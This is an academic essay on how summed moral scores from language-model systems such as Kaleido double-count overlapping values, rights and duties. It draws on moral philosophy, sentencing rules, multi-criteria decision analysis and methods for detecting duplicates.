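Tucker's reply convincingly defends the metaphor, but it is less reassuring about a program that adds scores. A physical scale can't register the processor twice, because the processor is inside the phone, but a program can add both if they appear on separate lines of a written list. Maguire and Snedegar remark that an ordinary person listing pros and cons would not enter both "red" and "bright red". Kaleido's output for the baby's candy suggests that language models do make overlapping entries of this kind.

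### Whether an act's goodness is a further reason

Models can also list general praise or blame beside the facts that justify it, such as "a duty to do the right thing" next to autonomy and honesty. In a related debate, T. M. Scanlon holds that to be good is to have other properties that give people reasons, and that goodness itself gives none. Derek Parfit mostly agreed but thought that a medicine's being the best can be a reason to take it. He called that reason derivative and said it would be odd to claim three reasons to take a medicine, namely that it is the safest, the most effective and the best.

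Stratton-Lake (2017), in *The buck passing account of value*, argues that Parfit's position is unstable. The fact that a medicine reduces fever is different from the fact that it is good, so if both are reasons, they are two reasons. If the goodness has no weight, it is hard to see how it counts in favour of anything, and if it has some, Parfit must explain why that weight doesn't add. Parfit might say that goodness inherits its weight from the facts that make the medicine good, but if it literally did, those facts would have no weight left. Cullity's example of the arm may show how a weight can be real and still not add, although Cullity admits that a derivative reason isn't literally part of its source.

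Stratton-Lake suggests that goodness can be a reason for somebody who doesn't know what makes the thing good. A patient who has heard only that a medicine is good has a reason to take it. Once he learns that it reduces fever, its goodness gives him no further reason.

The three philosophers disagree about whether goodness is a reason, but none of them thinks it adds to the total once the good-making facts are known. An item such as "a duty to do the right thing" should therefore contribute zero when the specific considerations are already on the list. Leaving it in is risky because the model must assign it to a side, and will probably pick the one it already favours. In the doctor's case, adding 0.8 to the doctor's side for such an item would change the total from −0.765 to +0.035, although the item contains no information about the patient.

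### Autonomy, self-determination and respect

The three items against the doctor may be one concern. On this reading, the patient has a right to direct his own life because doing so is valuable, and the doctor has a duty to respect his choices because he has that right. Only autonomy then goes into the sum, and the total is +0.555, as before.

On another reading, the right adds a constraint on how the doctor may treat this patient. A constraint can forbid an act even when the act would promote the value that the right protects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing one innocent person to save two strangers is presumably wrong, although two lives are worth more than one. The right to life therefore seems to contribute something that the value of life does not. Its force may be limited, since the entry adds that killing one person to save a billion is presumably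 permissible.

A similar example involves autonomy. Suppose a colleague is about to deceive five other patients about their treatment, and the doctor can prevent it only by keeping the sixth patient's diagnosis from him. If each person's autonomy has a strength of 0.72, withholding the diagnosis protects 3.60 and sacrifices 0.72, a net gain of 2.88. Someone who thinks autonomy is only a value to promote should approve. Someone who still thinks the doctor wrongs the sixth patient believes there is a further reason against withholding the diagnosis, and that reason must be stronger than 2.88 to decide the matter. In a system that multiplies each item's relevance by its valence, both capped at 1, no single item can contribute more than 1, so a serious constraint may need a rule other than addition.

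The verdict in the original case depends on the reading. If the right counts separately at full strength and respect is left out, the total is −0.165 and withholding the diagnosis is wrong. But the right may be only partly separate from the value. If the duty of respect counts 0.15 against withholding because of the doctor's condescension, the total is +0.405 before counting the right. Withholding is then wrong if more than 0.405 of the right's 0.72, or about 56%, is separate from the value.

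A patient's right that his doctor respect his choices and the doctor's duty to respect them are usually the same relation, described from each side. To decide whether the doctor's condescension deserves its own weight, we have to look at cases in which it occurs alone.

### A test using separating cases

The example of the five patients works because it separates the value from the right. The same method can test any two considerations. If A and B both count against an act, we can find or imagine a case in which A is present and B is absent, with everything else as similar as possible, and ask whether the objection to the act is weaker than when both are present. We can then do the same with B present and A absent.

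| When B is removed | When A is removed | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| The case weakens | The case weakens | Both, minus any part they share |
| The case weakens | No change, or A can't be removed | B only |
| No change, or B can't be removed | The case weakens | A only |
| No change | No change | Either one, once |

Vic's pain falls in the second row, with pain as A and severe pain as B. A shot that caused only mild pain would be less bad, but no shot could cause severe pain without causing pain, so severe pain is the item to count. Bill's two vaccines fall in the last row, because he is still protected if either one is missing.

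To test whether respect counts separately from autonomy, suppose the doctor's patient has only an hour to live and no decisions left to make. Withholding the diagnosis no longer interferes with any plans, so if it still seems somewhat wrong to manage him like a child, respect has weight of its own. To test autonomy, suppose instead that the doctor wants the patient to know but carelessly sends the letter to an old address. The patient loses the same chance to plan, but nobody has condescended to him. If this still seems bad because of the lost chance, autonomy also has weight of its own. The pair then belongs in the first row, with a shared part to subtract.

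The test works best when the two sides are close, because otherwise removing an item can weaken one side without changing the verdict. Maguire and Snedegar use a near tie. If the reason not to give the dog a treat is slightly stronger than the reason provided by her happiness, the further fact that a sentient creature will be happy cannot change the verdict.

Moral philosophers have long used pairs of cases like this to find out what matters. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, describes the method as changing one factor while holding the others fixed, and connects it with the assumption that reasons do not interfere with one another. When reasons do interfere, the result can mislead. Removing the rain from a hot, wet afternoon strengthens the case against running, but this doesn't show that rain is a reason to run. Removing the patient's competence weakens the case against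 the doctor, but competence may be a condition on the weight of autonomy rather than a separate reason. When a judgment changes, it helps to ask whether the removed fact mattered by itself or only changed the weight of something else.

A separating case can also introduce a new reason by accident. If the doctor had to tell the sixth patient an outright lie to protect the other five, a reader might object to the lie rather than to any loss of self-determination. The example therefore has the doctor withhold the diagnosis, as in the original case. Even with an example that avoids this problem, people may disagree about whether the right adds anything to the value, and that is a moral disagreement that no test of wording can settle.

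### How courts avoid counting a fact twice

Criminal courts face this problem in sentencing. The Sentencing Council for England and Wales warns judges against double counting in its guidelines. For many offences, a judge first chooses a category based on the offender's culpability and the harm done, which sets a starting point for the sentence. The judge then adjusts the sentence for aggravating and mitigating factors. These adjustments should not count again any fact that the judge used to choose the category or that is part of the offence itself.

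A judge sentencing someone for causing death by dangerous driving can't treat the death as an aggravating factor, because the offence already requires a death. If a judge has put a theft in a high category because the thief planned it carefully, the planning shouldn't lengthen the sentence a second time. The judge could still count an unusually large loss to the victim, because that is a different fact, even if careful planning made it possible.

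Judges work through the facts in order and know what went into the starting point, so they can check whether they have already counted each new factor. Kaleido lacks this advantage because it scores each consideration separately and keeps no record from one item to the next.

### Scores as parts of the verdict or as evidence for it

So far, a contribution has stood for part of what makes an act right or wrong. The patient's loss of control over his last months is part of what makes the doctor's silence wrong, and its score measures how much the loss matters. On this reading, a repeated item adds nothing, because giving the loss a second name doesn't make the silence any worse.

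One can also read a score as evidence about whether the act is wrong. This reading partly fits Kaleido's relevance scores, because they are close to a prediction of what GPT-4 would have listed. A second item with the same content may then add evidence if its author arrived at it independently.

Suppose the chance that an act is wrong starts at 50%, and an adviser is three times as likely to object if it is wrong as if it isn't. One objection raises the chance to 75%. If a second, equally reliable adviser independently objects, the chance rises to 90%, because the odds triple again, from 3:1 to 9:1. If the second adviser only repeats the first, the chance stays at 75%. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their strengths add when expressed as logarithms. Nair mentions a result of this kind for reasons that are independent in a suitable probabilistic sense. In *The Additive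 Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, Leitgeb proposes axioms on which the strengths of reasons for belief add if the reasons do not overlap.

In Stratton-Lake's example of evidence losing its force, muddy tyre tracks leading to a closed garage suggest that the car is inside, which in turn suggests that somebody is home. But a visitor who has already seen the car through the window learns nothing more from the tracks about whether anyone is home. Two recommendations can fail to add up for a similar reason. Maguire and Snedegar note that two friends who both tell you to see a movie may have read the same review.

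Suppose a nurse, a lawyer and the patient's daughter consider the doctor's case separately. The nurse objects on grounds of autonomy, the lawyer cites the right to self-determination and the daughter asks for respect. Even if all three have the same concern in mind, their agreement is some evidence that the doctor is wrong, and it should make an observer more confident in the verdict. But it doesn't make the wrong more serious, so adding it to the 0.72 for autonomy would mix a measure of confidence with a measure of strength.

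Suppose a model has listed autonomy as a consideration against an act and then adds a right to self-determination. How much the second item counts as extra evidence depends on how much more likely the model is to add it when the act is wrong than when it isn't, given that autonomy is already listed. If the model adds the right nearly every time it lists autonomy, the ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1 and the right adds almost no evidence. Running the model again doesn't solve this, because the second run repeats the same habits of wording.

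## Building a list of considerations that can be added

A separating case tests only one pair of considerations, but officials who compare sites for a hospital or routes for a road need to check a whole list. Many use multi-criteria decision analysis, in which an analyst scores each option on several criteria, weights the scores and adds them up. The theory behind the method gives the conditions under which adding is legitimate, and much of the practical work is rewriting the list to meet them.

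### When scores can be summed

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, define the central model, the additive value function. Each option *x* has a level xᵢ on each criterion *i*, and each criterion has a function vᵢ that turns levels into scores. The model holds if, for any two options,

x is at least as good as y exactly when Σ vᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Σ vᵢ(yᵢ)

In practice, analysts usually separate scores from weights. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, writes the value of an option *a* as

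V(a) = Σ wⱼ vⱼ(a)

where vⱼ(a) is the option's score on criterion *j*, often from 0 to 100, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Morton compares the weights to exchange rates, because a point on one criterion may be worth more than a point on another.

The main condition for adding scores is mutual preferential independence, which means that preferences over some criteria must not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. If two options are alike in some respect, that shared level should not affect their ranking. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) states the condition in terms of trade-offs. How much of one criterion someone would give up for another must not depend on the level of a third.

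Bouyssou and Pirlot state the theorem that connects this condition to addition. Suppose at least three criteria matter, meaning that a change on any one of them alone can make an option better or worse. Suppose also that someone can rank all the options consistently, every combination of levels is possible, and two technical conditions hold. Then an additive value function exists if and only if the ranking is mutually preferentially independent. With only two criteria, the theorem needs one more condition.

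One technical condition, solvability, requires finely graded levels. If one level makes an option better than its rival and another makes it worse, some level in between must make the two equally good. The other, the Archimedean condition, requires roughly that enough equal steps on a criterion will exceed any difference. Anyone who thinks no number of equally valuable small benefits could outweigh a death rejects this condition, and a sum of ordinary numbers can't represent that view.

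The proof measures one criterion against another, much as we measure length with copies of a rod. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a consultant looking for an office would accept five more minutes of commuting to raise the share of his clients nearby from 70% to 78%, and the same five minutes to raise it from 78% to 88%. The two increases are therefore equally valuable, and more comparisons of this kind produce a full scale. The method works only if those five minutes are worth the same however the office does on the other criteria, which independence guarantees.

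Moral lists rarely have such finely graded levels. A scorer may know only that a consideration supports the act, opposes it or could do either. Independence is then necessary but not sufficient for additive scores to exist. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a ranking of nine options, with three levels on each of two criteria, that satisfies independence although no additive scores fit it. For a finite set of judgments, a standard optimisation program can check whether any additive scores would reproduce them.

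The theorem also doesn't determine how high a total must be for an act to be right. Adding a constant to every score on one criterion leaves all comparisons between options unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The rule that an act is right if its total is above zero therefore needs a different basis. The simplest is to read each contribution as the difference between the act's score and its alternative's, because any added constant then cancels. In the doctor's case, −0.72 for autonomy would mean that withholding the diagnosis scores 0.72 lower on autonomy than disclosing it, and a negative total would mean that disclosure is better.

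On this reading, a consideration that both options serve equally contributes nothing. The doctor will go on treating the patient whether or not he discloses the diagnosis, so a "duty to provide care" should drop out of the comparison. A model that evaluates only one action could easily count that duty in the doctor's favour.

### When a benefit depends on consent

Medical consent shows how independence can fail. Suppose an operation would restore all the movement in a patient's knee but cause a month of pain, while a brace would restore some movement without pain. Let the invented scores be 8 for full movement, 3 for partial movement and −3 for the month of pain. If the patient has agreed to treatment, the operation scores 5 and the brace 3.

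Now suppose he has refused all treatment, and that a benefit forced on someone counts for only a quarter as much. Full movement is worth 2 and partial movement 0.75, but the pain is as bad as before. The operation scores −1 and the brace 0.75, so the brace is less bad.

No additive function can produce both rankings. Consent is the same for the two treatments in each comparison, so its score cancels out. The same scores for movement and pain would then have to favour the operation in one comparison and the brace in the other.

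More movement is better with or without consent, so looking at movement alone would not reveal the problem. Lopes, Bana e Costa and colleagues (2013) distinguish the direction of a preference from its size in *Using MACBETH with the Choquet Integral Fundamentals to Model Interdependencies*. In their example, lower noise peaks at night are better however noisy the day is, but how much better may depend on the daytime noise. A moral scorer that reports only how clearly a consideration supports an act can get every direction right and still miss this kind of dependence.

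Someone might reply that the restored movement is just as good for a patient who refused treatment, and that forcing it on him is a separate and serious wrong. On that view, the scores for movement and pain don't change, and they can be added along with a large negative score for the missing consent. Whether a list can be added therefore depends partly on the moral view it expresses.

The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, recommends two simple repairs before anyone tries a more complicated model. An analyst can combine the dependent criteria into one, such as "benefit the patient has agreed to". Or the analyst can set a minimum standard and reject every option below it, which here means removing treatments without consent before scoring the rest. (Models that don't simply add are a further possibility, discussed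 later.)

### Dependence, redundancy and correlation

Preferential dependence is easy to confuse with redundancy and with statistical correlation, although each calls for a different response.

| Relation | Meaning | Moral example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential dependence | The worth of one consideration changes with the level of another | A medical benefit counts for less without consent | Combine the two, set a minimum or use another model |
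| Redundancy | Two considerations measure the same thing | "Keeping a promise" and "being true to one's word" | Count the concern once |
| Correlation | Two considerations rise and fall together across the options but matter separately | Honesty about a used car's faulty brakes and the buyer's safety | Keep both |

In the car example, a seller can say nothing, hint at the problem or explain it fully. The more honest he is, the safer the buyer will be, so the scores for honesty and safety would be almost identical. But if the seller lies about the mileage of a safe car, only the honesty score drops, and most people would still object.

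Lopes and colleagues argue that correlation is a fact about the options and doesn't show how anyone values them. Safer roads usually cost more, for example, but a planner can judge an improvement in safety without knowing the price. They therefore advise analysts to ignore correlations unless the criteria are redundant.

British guidance is less clear. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) warns against dropping criteria merely because their scores are correlated, but allows it when performance on one clearly causes performance on the other. That exception is too broad, because a causal link justifies dropping the cause only if the cause matters solely for its effect. Spending on crash barriers clearly makes a road safer, yet an appraisal of the road needs both the cost and the safety. The seller's lie may also cause the buyer's accident and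 still be wrong in itself.

The Department for Communities and Local Government's manual offers a better test. A drug company is considering two compounds that have the same cost and expected profit and differ only in that one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that compound, it values medical need for more than profit, and both criteria can stay even though their scores will be correlated. A company interested only in profit would be indifferent, so medical need would be a redundant criterion for it. The manual concludes that nobody can identify double counting without knowing what the organisation values.

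The manual also claims that checking for independence will reveal double counting, because someone who scores a redundant criterion will want to look at the score for the other one. This is doubtful for exact duplicates. A model can score "being true to one's word" without seeing its score for "keeping a promise", and will give both nearly the same score. Both criteria pass the check, and the sum still counts the promise twice.

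Partly redundant criteria are more likely to fail an independence check. In Morton's example, a house buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. The two criteria are dependent because both serve the buyer's wish for somewhere to exercise. Replacing them with a single criterion, "facilities for exercise", removes both the dependence and the double counting.

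### Why only the total weight matters

Exact duplicates don't have to spoil a sum. If two criteria give every option the same score, so that v₁ = v₂, then

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ = (w₁ + w₂)v₁

Two duplicate criteria work like a single criterion with their combined weight. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same total as 0.9 and 0.1, or as 1 and 0. The same is true of three or more duplicates, so no amount of data about choices could reveal the "true" weight of each. The theorem above determines the relative sizes of the scores, but it assumes that every combination of levels is possible. That assumption fails for duplicates, since no act keeps a promise while breaking one's word.

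The error comes from weighting each duplicate as if it were the only statement of the concern. Suppose autonomy, self-determination and respect are exact duplicates in the doctor's case, each with a valence of −0.80. Their relevance scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, which add up to 2.45, so the concern contributes −1.96. If someone had instead given the whole concern a weight of 0.90 and split it into three weights of 0.30, it would have contributed −0.72. With the support unchanged at 1.275, the total is −0.685 when the duplicates are weighted separately and +0.555 when they share one weight.

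Kaleido's relevance scores can't provide that combined weight because the model scores each item separately. Decision analysts avoid a related mistake by not asking how important a criterion is in general. Morton considers such questions meaningless, and Bouyssou and Pirlot call asking them a common but critical mistake. The 2024 guidance explains why using the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important in general, but it should have little weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe.

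Analysts instead ask how much it would matter to move from the worst level on one criterion to the best, with the other criteria fixed. Morton has a house buyer imagine a fairy godmother who offers to improve one feature of a bad house at a time. The question has no sensible answer when two criteria are duplicates, because a patient can't gain autonomy, for example, while his self-determination stays the same. If the person setting the weights objects that one item can't change without the other, the two probably belong under one criterion.

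### Requirements on a list

In 1976, the American decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the five standard requirements for a set of criteria. These requirements are easy to rephrase as questions about a list of moral considerations.

| Requirement | Question about a moral list |
|---|---|
| Complete | Does it include every concern that could affect the verdict? |
| Operational | Can someone tell how well each action does on each item? |
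| Decomposable | Can someone judge each item, or small group of items, without the rest? |
| Non-redundant | Does each concern enter only once? |
| Minimal | Is the list as short as the other requirements allow? |

The version of this list that Morton credits to Keeney and Raiffa explicitly includes preferential independence and adds that criteria should distinguish between the options. That addition would exclude the doctor's duty to provide care as a criterion.

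The requirements can conflict, because a longer list is more likely to be complete but has more room for redundant items. According to the Department for Communities and Local Government, a typical analysis has between six and twenty criteria, although a decision about where to put a nuclear waste facility may need more than a hundred. Kaleido's eight or so considerations are therefore not many by the field's standards. But the lists are made without a step in which somebody compares the items with one another.

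Language models have had trouble with that step when asked for the objectives behind a decision. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert found that most of the objectives models proposed were reasonable individually, but the sets were redundant, hard to decompose and missing important items. INFORMS reports in *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* that Simon and Siebert compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 with professional analysts' work from six published studies, rating each set on nine criteria. Newer models may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a list by checking its items one at a time, as the annotators of Kaleido's training data did.

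### From means to ends

Simon and Siebert also found that the models often listed means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve something else. A fundamental or "ends" objective matters in itself, at least for the decision at hand. Listing a means objective beside the end it serves is a common source of double counting.

Keeney's method for telling means from ends is to ask of each item, "Why does that matter?" If it matters because of another concern, the item is at least partly a means, and the analyst asks the same question about that concern. The analyst stops when the only answer is that the concern matters in itself. The Government Analysis Function recommends a similar technique, called laddering, in which the analyst also asks "how?" to move from an end to the ways of achieving it.

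Sorensen and colleagues show eight considerations for "gambling with my boss", one of Kaleido's published examples. They include professionalism as a value, a right to a safe and professional workplace, a duty to keep a professional relationship with the boss and a duty to uphold company policies. Following company policies may matter because breaking them could cost the gambler his job, but that harm belongs under financial well-being, which is already on the list. Or the policies may matter because they protect colleagues from a boss who favours his gambling partners. In that case, fairness to colleagues, which is not on the list, should replace the duty to uphold company policies.

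Asking the question can therefore add concerns to the list as well as remove them. If the policies protect both the gambler's job and his colleagues, the two should be listed separately.

### The doctor's list as a value tree

A value tree puts the overall aim at the top, divides it into broad concerns, and keeps dividing those until the items are specific enough to score. Only the items at the ends of the branches receive scores. The Government Analysis Function suggests a tree when there are more than about seven criteria, but a tree makes even the doctor's five considerations clearer.

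Autonomy and self-determination both lead to the patient's control over the time he has left, at least for someone who doesn't count the right as a separate constraint. The duty of respect divides, as before, between that control and his objection to the doctor's condescension. Compassion leads back to his emotional well-being, which matters in itself. The result is a tree with two branches and three items to score:

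- Treating this patient well
  - His standing as an adult in charge of his own life
    - Control over the time he has left (autonomy, self-determination and most of respect)
    - Freedom from condescension (the rest of respect)
  - His welfare
    - Freedom from distress (emotional well-being and compassion)

With the earlier scores, control contributes −0.72, condescension −0.15 and freedom from distress +0.855. The total is −0.015, so withholding the diagnosis is still narrowly "wrong". The original list gave −0.765, which looked like a clear result. Removing the repetition on only one side would have reversed the verdict, since the total was +0.405 with compassion still counted separately.

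Completeness matters more when the total is this close to zero. None of the five original considerations covers other patients' trust in doctors, which could suffer if they learned that doctors hide bad news. Even a contribution of −0.05 would more than quadruple the margin. A consideration on the other side, such as the physical danger of shock to a patient with a weak heart, could just as easily reverse the verdict.

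The tree must still be tested for independence. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to watch for anyone who hesitates to give a score and says "it depends". Here, a reader might say that the value of sparing the patient distress depends on whether he wanted to be spared. If he had asked to hear everything, comfort he never agreed to might count for only half as much, and the total would fall to −0.44. If he had asked not to be told, the doctor's silence might respect his control over his life, and that item could count for silence instead of against it.

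Trees can also limit the effect of adding more items. Under a common scheme, the branches below each point have local weights that add up to 1, and an item's overall weight is the product of the local weights along the path to it. Suppose someone divides "control over the time he has left" into choosing his treatment and settling his affairs, with local weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If both have the original item's valence, they contribute −0.432 and −0.288, which still add up to −0.72, so the split doesn't increase the concern's total contribution as it could on a flat list.

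This protection works only if overlapping items are on the same branch. If autonomy were under "rights" and respect under "professional duties", each branch would have its own weight and the shared concern would count twice. A tree organised by values, rights and duties, the three types that Kaleido uses, would separate many of the items that overlap most. People also tend to give a concern more total weight when they see it split into parts, so the weights have to be set carefully even in a well-organised tree.

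Items on a branch should be different parts of the concern above them, and the Government Analysis Function warns against listing ways to achieve that concern instead. For a training centre, "training capacity" can be divided into indoor and outdoor capacity, but "number of trainers" doesn't belong there, because hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity. In the doctor's tree, "hearing the diagnosis promptly" would be the same mistake, because it helps the patient control his remaining time but isn't part of that control.

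### What a short list leaves out

A short list is easier to add, but it can hide distinctions that people care about. If the doctor's list mentions only control over the time left, it no longer shows that the patient may have a right to the information. A right identifies who has a complaint, which a general value of control does not. If the doctor violated the right, he would owe this patient an apology. The right may therefore affect what the doctor should do afterwards, even if it adds nothing to the total.

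In *Modelling Multicriteria Value Interactions with Reasoning Maps*, Rodrigues, Montibeller and colleagues describe a similar loss in decision analysis. Groups often begin by drawing a map of how their concerns affect one another, sometimes with hundreds of entries. Analysts can follow its chains of means and ends to find a few independent criteria for an additive model, but the model omits the connections that made the map informative. In some fields, including healthcare, decision makers don't want to give up so many of their indicators. Rodrigues and colleagues instead score options on a simplified map, which allows interactions but requires a more complicated formula than a sum.

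A simpler response is to keep one list for display and another for adding. The Department for Communities and Local Government accepts that officials may want to see one effect from several points of view. An appraisal of a road scheme might show both the number of accidents avoided and the money saved by avoiding them. Officials need to remove the repetition only when they choose between the options. A moral scorer could show its users autonomy, self-determination and respect, note that they share a concern, and add only the items at the ends of the tree.

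Neither list will be neutral between moral theories, because people disagree about where the chain of "why" questions should stop. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, may say that control over one's last months matters because people who have it usually spend those months better. Control then moves to the welfare branch, and its weight depends on how much better those months would be. A Kantian, who thinks people are owed respect whatever the consequences, would leave it where it is. Sorensen and colleagues take no firm position on whether all values reduce to one, but a person building a tree has to decide at least which values to treat as separate in that case.

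The Department for Communities and Local Government found the same difficulty in public decisions. It doubts that most large problems have a single correct grouping of criteria, and expects that groups with very different views of a contentious issue may need long negotiations to agree on one.

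## Finding overlaps in a generated list

Officials can negotiate a value tree for one decision, but a system that generates a new list for every action has to find the overlaps automatically. Kaleido already finds some of them with its filter for near-repeats.

### How Kaleido filters its candidates

Sorensen and colleagues give the filter as an algorithm with these steps:

1. Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties for the action.
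2. It scores each candidate for relevance and sorts them from most to least relevant.
3. Starting at the top, it drops any candidate whose relevance is below a threshold. Values, rights and duties each have their own threshold.
4. It compares the candidate with the items of the same type that it has already kept. One comparison counts shared words. The other uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
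5. It keeps the candidate only if both similarity scores are below their limits for every one of those items.

When two candidates of the same type are too similar, the filter keeps the more relevant one because it reaches that one first. If a candidate partly repeats an earlier item, the filter either keeps it at full weight or removes it.

The biggest gap is that step 4 compares only items of the same type, so Kaleido never checks a value against a right or a duty. This is how "respect for others' property" and "duty to respect others' property" could both stay on the list for the baby's candy, despite their nearly identical wording. Saving computation can't be the reason for the restriction, since even 100 candidates make only 4,950 pairs. The restriction suits a system built for display, and becomes a fault only when somebody adds the scores.

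### Eight considerations about driving fast

One of Kaleido's published outputs, for "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", has eight items left after filtering. The last column of this table is an interpretation of Kaleido's explanations, not part of its output.

| Item | Type | Direction | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Value | Supports | Saving time |
| Safety | Value | Opposes | Safety |
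| Rule-following | Value | Opposes | Obeying the law |
| Law-abiding behavior | Value | Opposes | Obeying the law |
| Right to freedom of movement | Right | Either | Freedom of movement |
| Right to safety | Right | Opposes | Safety |
| Right to life and physical integrity | Right | Opposes | Safety |
| Duty to follow traffic laws | Duty | Opposes | Obeying the law |

Six items count against the action, but they reflect only two concerns. If every item for or against the action had a strength of 1, the total would be −5. Counting each concern once would make it −1. The verdict is the same either way, but double counting makes it look far more secure than it should.

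Eight items make 28 pairs, and Kaleido never compared 19 of them because the two items were of different types. Six pairs repeat a concern. Four of those six join items of different types, such as "safety" and "right to safety". Kaleido did compare the other two, "rule-following" with "law-abiding behavior" and the right to safety with the right to life, but kept both items each time. Comparing across types would therefore help, but the filter would also need to recognise paraphrases better.

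Repetition can also multiply a mistake. Kaleido counted the duty to follow traffic laws, "including speed limits", against the action, but the maximum speed of a road may just be its speed limit, and driving at the limit is legal. If that was a misreading, the sum includes it three times.

### What the filter improved

Sorensen and colleagues tested the filter by running Kaleido without it. Crowdworkers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations, with two workers judging each pair of lists.

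| Share of comparisons Kaleido won against GPT-4 (%) | With the filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 55.5 | 50.0 |
| Coverage | 65.1 | 60.5 |
| Accuracy | 58.9 | 52.9 |

The lists averaged 8.2 items in both versions, so the repeats probably displaced other considerations. The evidence is modest. With 400 judgments per version, chance could fairly easily produce a gap of 5.5 points, and the two workers agreed on the overall preference only 57% of the time. Still, all three measures moved in the same direction.

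The workers saw only the names of the considerations, so their preferences don't show whether the filter makes the sums more accurate. The paper's tests of the summed verdicts don't include a run without the filter, so its effect on verdicts is unknown.

There is also a reason to expect a small effect. The researchers chose the filter's thresholds to make Kaleido's lists match GPT-4's as closely as possible in wording, and GPT-4's lists repeat themselves across types. For someone who robs to eat, GPT-4 listed survival as a value and also a duty to survive, then a right to property and also a duty to respect others' property. Its instructions asked for values, rights and duties under separate headings, which invites this. Tuning a filter to reproduce such lists gives it no reason to remove their repeats. (The dataset's documentation reports no known redundancies, probably with duplicate records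 in mind.)

### Shared words and embeddings

Counting shared words takes very little computation and catches repeats that use the same vocabulary. On moral lists, stock phrases such as "right to" make different considerations look similar. A common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both combined. "Respect for others' property" and "duty to respect others' property" share three of six words, which gives 0.5. "Right to safety" and "right to privacy" share two of four, also 0.5, so no threshold can flag the first pair without flagging the second. If a program first deletes "right", "duty", "to" and "for", the scores become 1 and 0.

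*Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that draws recommendations from medical papers and gives rarer words more influence than common ones.

A check that compares words will not match "rule-following" with "law-abiding behavior", however it treats stock phrases, because the two have no word in common. *DecomposeRL* (2026) used a word-based check on factual claims that caught near-duplicates but missed paraphrases, so it added a check with embeddings. It removed a training claim if its similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.70, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. It used a higher limit of 0.90 to keep training claims separate from test claims, so even one project may need different limits for different purposes.

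Raising such a limit keeps more distinct items separate but also leaves more near-duplicates. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) describes this problem in a system that collects risks from company documents. The system uses a limit of 0.85, which its designers picked without comparing alternatives. It also groups items that are connected only through a chain of similar pairs. On a moral list, this could group privacy with loyalty if both resemble confidentiality, although few people would equate them.

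Embedding similarity is a better measure of whether two texts share a topic than of whether they make the same point. "Right to know one's diagnosis" and "right not to know one's diagnosis" differ by only one word and would probably get similar embeddings, but they can support opposite actions.

Even with plain factual claims, groups made using embeddings need a lot of manual correction. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) grouped claims from tweets with the same embedding model that Kaleido uses. Researchers then reviewed the groups by hand, splitting some and merging others. This reduced 1,022 groups to 594 for tweets about US elections, and 442 to 237 for tweets about the football World Cup. The embeddings had evidently left many duplicates in separate groups.

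### Entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Fairly small models can test for entailment in each direction. If two texts entail each other, they are paraphrases. If only one entails the other, the pair may be like "the shot would cause Vic severe pain" and "the shot would cause Vic pain", where the first entails the second but not the reverse. Testing both directions therefore shows which item is more specific, which a similarity score can't do.

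A name like "autonomy" doesn't entail anything, so a program would first have to write each consideration as a sentence, such as "withholding the diagnosis takes a decision away from the patient". The test also misses partial overlap. Autonomy and the duty of respect overlap a good deal in the doctor's case, but neither entails the other.

Kaleido's filter doesn't test for entailment, but Sorensen and colleagues used an entailment model to check whether their dataset covered the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For each of 41 rights, the model picked the 20 closest entries, and the researchers decided by hand whether any of them matched. They found a match for 97.5% of the rights. Having a model make a shortlist and a person decide is also a sensible way to look for overlaps.

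### Asking a model to judge redundancy

A program can also ask a large language model directly whether two items overlap. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have a model check each new criterion in a rubric against those already there. *CriterAlign* (2026), which concerns judging computer code, tells its model to treat a new criterion as redundant if it has the same intent as an existing one, is a narrower or broader version of it, or has at least 70% of its meaning already covered. The instructions give "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" as an example of overlap.

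These rules catch both paraphrases and cases where one item contains another, such as "pain" within "severe pain", but they would be too crude for a moral sum. In the doctor's case, autonomy was assumed to cover 0.45 of the 0.60 scored for the duty of respect, or 75%. A model that applied the 70% rule would discard the whole duty, including the patient's separate objection to condescension. The order of the list also matters. If "avoiding harm" comes first, the model will reject "avoiding serious harm" as a narrower version, although the serious harm is the one to count.

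The instructions also have to distinguish opposite wordings that usually express one concern, such as a duty to be honest and a duty not to deceive, from those that express different concerns, such as a right to know and a right not to know. *SimulRAG* (2025), a system for answering scientific questions, instructs its model not to match a claim that something goes up with a claim that it goes down.

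In *APTER* (2026), the model reads the whole list and groups the overlapping criteria. For eight items, this takes one request instead of the 28 needed to judge each pair separately. It also lets the model identify when three items express the same concern.

So far there is little evidence that such judges are reliable. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tried several ways of asking models to find duplicate criteria. Removing every criterion that any request flagged also removed distinct ones, while removing only those that all requests flagged left duplicates in place. Even this more cautious approach did not consistently improve the rubrics.

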